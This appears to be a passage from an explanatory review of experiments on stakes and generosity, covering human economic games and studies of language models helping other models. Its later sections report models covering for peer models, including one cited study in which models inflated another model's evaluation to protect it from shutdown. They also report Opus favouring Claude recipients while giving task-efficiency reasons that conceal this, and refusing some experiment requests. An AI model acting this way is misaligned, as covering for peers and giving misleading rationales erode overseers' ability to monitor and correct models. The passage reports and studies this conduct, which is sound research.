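Because proposers were encouraged to make low offers, the shares they offered are not typical of how people behave without that encouragement. To check whether participants were reacting to their own poverty rather than to the stakes, the researchers let some of them earn an average of 493 rupees before the game. This made no significant difference to what proposers offered.

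In 2019, Larney, Rotella and Barclay combined the available experiments in a meta-analysis. Larger stakes had almost no effect on the share that proposers offered in the ultimatum game, and only slightly reduced the share that people gave in the dictator game. The two findings are compatible, because few experiments come close to 1,600 hours of wages. Larney and colleagues also caution that the Indian sample was fairly small for conclusions about people in general. (Polachek and colleagues have since given the same game to language models, which the next section covers.)

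### The prize, the cost and the need

"High stakes" can mean that there is a lot of money to divide, that the helper must give up a lot to help, or that the recipient badly needs help. These can have opposite effects, and many experiments change more than one at once.

Suppose that helping costs the helper c and gives the recipient b, and that the helper values the recipient's gain at a fraction w of their own. Helping is worthwhile if

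$$w\,b \ge c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad w \ge \frac{c}{b}.$$

If a favour costs 2 rupees and brings the recipient 4, the helper needs a w of at least one half. The threshold is the same if the favour costs 2,000 rupees and brings 4,000. On this simple model, raising the cost and benefit in proportion doesn't affect whether someone helps, which may be why most experiments find little effect of stakes on giving. Helping becomes less likely if only the cost rises, and more likely if the recipient is in greater need, because each rupee is then worth more to them.

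In the ultimatum game, by contrast, the cost of rejecting an offer grows with the stakes, but the satisfaction of punishing an unfair one probably doesn't grow a thousandfold. This would explain why very high stakes had such a strong effect on responders, even if people's concern for others stayed the same.

An experiment by Stark and colleagues shows how easily the size of the prize can be mistaken for generosity. They gave 958 people either $0.50 or $2 to share with a partner, in a dictator or an ultimatum game:

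| Game | Given from $0.50 | Given from $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | $0.15 (30%) | $0.55 (28%) |
| Ultimatum | $0.24 (48%) | $0.80 (40%) |

Stark and colleagues conclude that having more resources makes people more prosocial, because participants with more resources gave more cents. But these participants didn't give a larger share, and in the ultimatum game they gave a smaller one. The researchers also attribute the higher offers in the ultimatum game to feeling connected to the partner, but fear of losing the whole sum explains those offers at least as well.

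The misdelivered letters come closer to separating the three meanings. Raising the gift from €5 to €20 made the prize larger but had no clear effect on the return rate. Replacing the card with cash raised the cost of being honest, because the household could have kept the money, and poor households returned fewer letters. In an extra test with poor households, the postcard said that Joost was waiting for social housing and struggling to pay his bills. These households returned 53% of those letters, compared with 48% of the ordinary ones with a card.

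That test was too small to settle whether need matters. With 45 letters in the new condition, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 23. Van Doesum, Van Lange and colleagues (2022), in *People from lower social classes elicit greater prosociality*, varied what people knew about their partner's social class and found that they treated lower-class partners more generously. Compassion and whether people thought the partner deserved generosity both played a part, so need alone may not be enough to get help.

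## Models as helpers: the recipient's size and the cost of help

Two studies from 2026 tested whether status, the cost of helping and the size of the stakes affect language models too. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) gave five models the chance to help another model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 helped more when helping cost less, and when the other model sounded distressed or had more parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network). Polachek and colleagues had ten models play the ultimatum game for sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and only one model's offers fell steadily as the sum grew.

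### Regard for another model's welfare

Cassel and colleagues define welfare regard as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm others, for the others' own sake and not because they are useful. "Others" includes anything that might have a welfare, meaning that things can go better or worse for it. Whether language models have a welfare is an open question, but a model can act as if they do.

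The study measures only apparent regard, because the same action can have several motives. An agent that gives up computing time may care about the agent that receives it, or may think that sharing gets more work done for their common employer. An agent that adds a stop button to a distressing experiment may be avoiding anything that resembles harm. Cassel and colleagues argue that apparent regard still matters, because it affects how groups of agents behave and, if models have welfare, how well they fare.

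### Five models in seven settings

Besides Opus 4.8, the study tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Each model took the helper's role in seven settings:

- As a manager, the helper supervises an agent whose code an automated reviewer has mocked. It can comfort the agent.
- As a coworker, in three versions, the helper holds all of a shared resource and another agent has none. The resource is computing time, capacity for testing software, or a purchasing budget.
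- As a peer, the helper sees another agent on a forum failing at a difficult mathematical proof.
- As a monitor, the helper reads a conversation in which one agent insults another, and can intervene or let it continue.
- As a researcher, the helper designs an experiment that might distress the model it studies, for example by giving that model an impossible task.

The table shows how often each model helped in the first six settings. For computing time, it shows the average share of its own jobs that the helper gave up.

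| Setting | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager: comforts the agent | 69% | 16% | 45% | 1% | 34% |
| Coworker: computing jobs given up | 19% | 23% | 16% | 34% | 18% |
| Coworker: gives testing capacity | 36% | 95% | 86% | 88% | 98% |
| Coworker: gives purchasing money | 26% | 3% | 8% | 19% | 4% |
| Peer: comforts or praises | 15% | 5% | 22% | 0% | 30% |
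| Peer: offers to help | 3% | 3% | 29% | 0% | 12% |
| Monitor: intervenes | 68% | 24% | 62% | 97% | 56% |

In the researcher role, Opus voiced concern for the other model in 45% of cases and took a protective step in 56%. The figures were 21% and 36% for GPT-5.5, and 22% and 20% for Kimi. Gemini showed almost no concern.

Cassel and colleagues rank Opus first, averaging 38% across all nine measures, compared with 27–32% for the others. Opus's lead depends on the researcher setting. Across the seven rows in the table alone, Gemini averages 38%, Kimi 36%, Opus and Grok 34% each, and GPT-5.5 24%. Two Claude models also judged the work in the researcher setting, although they did not know which model had written it.

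No model was generous in every scenario. GPT-5.5 gave away testing capacity in 95% of sessions and purchasing money in only 3%, even though giving the money would have set back its own work less. A gift of testing capacity let the recipient finish all 12 of its batches but left the helper able to finish only four of its own six. A gift of $1,987 let the recipient buy all eight of its items and left the helper able to buy five of its own six. However, the purchasing prompt instructed agents to complete their assigned task "end to end", while the testing prompt instructed them to do what the situation called for.

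Opus was just as sensitive to its instructions. In the testing version, it nearly always gave when its assigned job was to divide capacity among all the agents, and almost never when its job was to get through its own service's backlog. Longer reasoning doesn't explain why it gave less often than any other model in the testing version, because it also ran at a high reasoning setting in the purchasing version, where it gave more often than any other model.

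Grok's zeros in the peer setting look more like incompetence than indifference. It got stuck in a loop of posting status updates, and 88% of its messages exactly duplicated earlier ones.

### The price of stepping in

To vary the cost of helping, Cassel and colleagues told Opus, acting as a monitor, how many other conversations would go unreviewed if it intervened:

| Conversations left unreviewed | Opus intervened |
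|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 92% |
| 10 | 68% |
| 30 | 48% |
| 60 | 35% |
| 100 | 28% |
| 200 | 18% |

The decline is smooth, but it covers only three of the six conversations the researchers tried. In the other three, Opus intervened 80–100% of the time at every price. Across all six, it would still have intervened in about half the cases or slightly more at the highest price.

This setup is also unusual because helping takes nothing from the helper. Instead, it leaves other conversations unreviewed, and one of those might contain another agent or a person who needs help. Opus may therefore have intervened less because it cared about those conversations too, whereas a person who gives less as giving gets more expensive may just be keeping more for themselves.

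### Distress, or being stuck?

In another test, Opus had about 12 minutes left and needed all of it to finish its own work. It saw a message from an agent working on a proof and could either reply or carry on. The message had five versions, from calm to demoralised, and Opus was asked for 150 decisions on each.

Opus replied to at most 1.3% of the messages at the three lowest levels of distress, 95% at the fourth and 100% at the fifth. Almost all of the increase came between the third and fourth levels. At the third level, the sender said that the proof was "just not clicking" and that it was regrouping. At the fourth, the sender said that it had been stuck for hours, was frustrated and doubted that it could finish.

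The fourth message therefore expresses stronger feelings than the third and also gives a better reason to think that the agent needs help. Opus may have responded to either difference. To separate them, researchers could compare a calm message from an agent that is completely stuck with an upset message from one that is about to finish.

Opus also did far less for the other agent in the full peer setting, where that agent was a live model that often complained about its failures. Opus gave comfort or praise in 15% of runs and offered help in 3%. A forced choice with one message on the screen probably overstates how much Opus would help during ordinary work, when it has to notice the message and realize on its own that it can reply.

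### Why larger models got more protection

The evidence on size comes from the researcher setting, where Cassel and colleagues asked Opus to build four kinds of experiment and changed only the name of the model to be studied. They made 32 requests for each of 66 openly available models, which ranged from 270 million to 2.8 trillion parameters. One kind of experiment was a search for the inputs that the model would most dislike. Another involved a false promise to donate money to a charity of the model's choice.

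Opus voiced more concern about larger models. The rank correlation between size and concern was 0.86, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly. The correlation between size and protective steps, such as refusing or letting the model quit the task, was 0.81. The prompts never stated a parameter count, but many model names include it, as in Qwen3-32B.

Opus may show more concern for larger models because it defers to status. People sometimes treat those of higher rank better, and a large model might count as high-ranking among AI systems. If Opus judged rank by ability, a model's ability should help predict how much concern Opus shows for it. But once size was accounted for, neither the models' scores on a standard knowledge test nor Opus's own guesses at those scores improved the prediction. Opus could still treat size itself as a mark of status, as people sometimes do with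 height.

Opus's written reasoning suggests a belief about moral standing instead. It wrote that lying to a model with 0.5 billion parameters "isn't a meaningful ethical issue", and that a 7-billion-parameter model was unlikely to suffer in a morally significant way. If so, Opus treats size as rough evidence of whether a model can be harmed. Cassel and colleagues think this may be reasonable, because parameter count may correlate with morally relevant capacities. But nobody has shown that any language model can suffer, and Opus's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

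Expected usefulness is the weakest explanation in its simple form, because the model under study could never help Opus in return. A more plausible version is that a very small model may not understand an offer to quit or an explanation afterwards, so there is less point in providing either. This could explain some of the missing safeguards but not the lack of voiced concern, since Opus raises its objections with the user, who can understand them whatever the model's size.

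The results for GPT-5.5 complicate all three explanations. Its name doesn't include a parameter count, and Opus voiced about as much concern for it as for an 80-billion-parameter model but protected it about as much as a 2-trillion-parameter one. Real model names are also associated with a developer, an age and a reputation. A cleaner experiment would invent a model and assign it a random size and a random test score. If concern still rose with size alone, reputation couldn't be the reason.

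### A preference for the family name

Opus showed regard in 48% of cases when the recipient was a Claude model and in 36% when it was not. In the testing version of the coworker setting, it gave to another Opus in 75% of sessions and to the other four models in 26%. Gemini also favoured its own family, mainly when acting as a manager or a peer. It offered help to 60% of struggling Gemini agents and 21% of others.

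Grok, by contrast, treated other Grok agents worse. This may be partly because Grok agents rarely make requests. When computing time ran short, they did so in 23% of runs, compared with at least 86% for every other model.

To test whether Opus was responding to the name or to the other agent's behavior, Cassel and colleagues changed the name Opus saw in the purchasing version. The table shows how often Opus gave money, out of 80 sessions in each cell.

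| Recipient's actual model | Shown as Opus 4.8 | Shown as GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 59% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 26% |

The name made a large difference and the actual model made almost none. This is the strongest causal evidence in the study, because the researchers changed only the name.

It is less clear that the preference reflects concern for another agent's welfare. In one session, Opus reasoned that "both parties are effectively me", which sounds more like self-interest. In another, it trusted the request because it came from the same model. Opus may also have expected a copy of itself to choose as it did, as in the earlier experiment with similarity scores.

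In 71% of Opus's sessions with Claude recipients, neither its output nor the summaries of its reasoning mentioned the recipient's identity. In the purchasing version, it usually described giving money to a Claude as efficient and withholding it from a non-Claude model as focusing on its task. Someone reading only those explanations would have no reason to suspect favouritism.

Some models favour their own model when giving help, but only in some settings. As a monitor, Opus at first intervened in 85% of cases for a recipient with its own name and 63% for other recipients, but in a larger rerun the gap shrank to about 3 points and could have been due to chance. Across all five models, only one of seven tests, which measured offers of help between peers, found a significant preference for the helper's own model. That result was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number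 of tests.

### The same regard can help the wrong agents

Cassel and colleagues think that welfare regard could make groups of agents safer or more dangerous. Agents that care about each other might avoid escalating conflicts, and might deal with problems that each would otherwise leave to another. They might also cooperate where purely selfish agents would defect.

But some safety methods depend on agents not cooperating. Developers may use one model to check another's work, and the check fails if the two cover for each other. An agent that cares about its peers might also want to spare them monitoring, retraining and shutdown. Cassel and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Potter and colleagues in which all eight leading models acted to protect another model from shutdown, for example by inflating its evaluation. They also cite the July attack on Hugging Face, where METR found that agents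 had joined out of "a general inclination to help their peers". It isn't known whether those agents cared about each other's welfare or saw the whole group as a single self.

The study found no link between regard and collusion, and no agent secretly sabotaged an experiment. Opus objected openly, mostly to experiments the researchers thought mattered little for safety. It built every experiment in the two most valuable categories, which measured cheating under pressure and emotional instability. It refused or rewrote every request to train a model to misreport its inner states, and 51% of requests for distressing experiments when the user said they weren't for research.

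Refusing that last kind of request may have been good judgement, because such training could make a model harder to oversee. But the same willingness to refuse could one day stop people from correcting a model that needs correction. Caring more about a model because of its name adds to the problem, because a Claude model that monitors other Claude models might be more lenient with them.

### Ten models divide up to 200,000 rupees

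The tests on Opus varied the cost of helping or the recipient's need, while Polachek and colleagues varied the sum to be divided. They reused the instructions from the high-stakes experiment in Indian villages and added a fifth sum, 200,000 rupees, ten times the largest that people had played for. The models played both the ultimatum game, where the recipient can refuse the offer, and the dictator game. The table shows the average share each model offered in the ultimatum game and whether it generally offered more there than in the dictator game.

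| Proposer | 20 | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 | More than as dictator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24% | 17% | 14% | 12% | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 44% | 43% | 42% | 48% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 35% | 37% | 37% | 34% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 35% | No |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 36% | 37% | 28% | 37% | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9% | 39% | 39% | 28% | 10% | Yes |
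| GPT-4 | 17% | 18% | 32% | 25% | 20% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 23% | 37% | 8% | 14% | 13% | Yes |
| Kimi K1.5 | 5% | 1% | 19% | 1% | 0% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6% | 3% | 4% | 3% | 2% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | No |

(The paper's list of model identifiers gives GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in place of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, so those two names are uncertain.)

Half of the models offered more when the recipient could refuse, as people usually do, while the other half mostly offered less. GPT-4 gave away nearly half when the recipient had to accept, but only 17–32% when the recipient could refuse and leave GPT-4 with nothing. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models fail to understand the threat of refusal.

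Another possible explanation is the wording of the prompts. The ultimatum prompt includes a fairly long argument that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer the minimum. The dictator prompt contains similar but shorter advice. A model that follows advice may have offered less in the ultimatum game because that prompt contained more of it. Such advice can have a strong effect. As a dictator, DeepSeek-R1 gave away almost nothing here, but 28 of 100 points in Li and Shirado's version, which did not recommend giving the minimum.

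Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose offers fell at every step, though GPT-5.1's fell at each step up to 20,000 rupees, the largest sum that people played for. Eight of the ten models offered a smaller share of 20,000 rupees than of 20. Most models' offers therefore fell overall, as people's did, but with jumps along the way for no obvious reason. In a regression over all the sums, no model's offers declined more than half as steeply as people's.

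Polachek and colleagues found that four models were consistently more generous than people, two were consistently less generous, and four were more or less generous depending on the sum. A model's capability didn't reliably predict its generosity. Google's newer model offered far more than its older Gemini model, but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, offered about as little as the older Gemini.

GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 reduced their offers by about 15 percentage points when the prompt said that they already had 493 rupees, whereas earnings before the game had made no significant difference to the villagers' offers.

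### Remembered studies and imaginary money

Some of the resemblance to people probably comes from published research in the training text. In one game, DeepSeek-R1 wrote "I remember from studies" in its reasoning, added that proposers tend to offer 30–40% and that responders often reject offers below 20%, and offered 25%.

The more generous models' offers also resembled the textbook human result more than those of the villagers who received these instructions. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 offered between 37% and 45% on average, close to the usual human figure of about 40%. The villagers, whose instructions encouraged low offers, averaged 19%. If the models were predicting how a person would respond to this prompt, their offers should have been closer to 19%. Testing them on a disguised version of the game, with an unfamiliar story and no mention of proposers and responders, would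 show how much of their behaviour depends on recognising it.

The prompt also told every model to respond as if it were human. When the researchers repeated that instruction at the end, Kimi K1.5's offers rose by an estimated 30 points, more than they differed between any two sums of money, while Sonnet 4.5's fell by 7. The models seem to have been playing the role of a human, and repeating the instruction was enough to change how they played it.

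Higher stakes gave the villagers more to lose, but they changed only the number in a model's prompt, because no model could receive or spend the rupees. The experiment can therefore show what a model associates with large sums, but not whether it becomes more selfish when it has more to lose.

A model's assigned work may be a better stake than money, because developers train models to finish tasks. In Cassel and colleagues' computing setting, agents ran jobs on a real scheduler and permanently lost any that didn't finish in time. This doesn't prove that losing a job matters to the model, but the loss affects something the model was working towards. Researchers could repeat the ultimatum game with computing time that both agents need, and vary the amount they divide.
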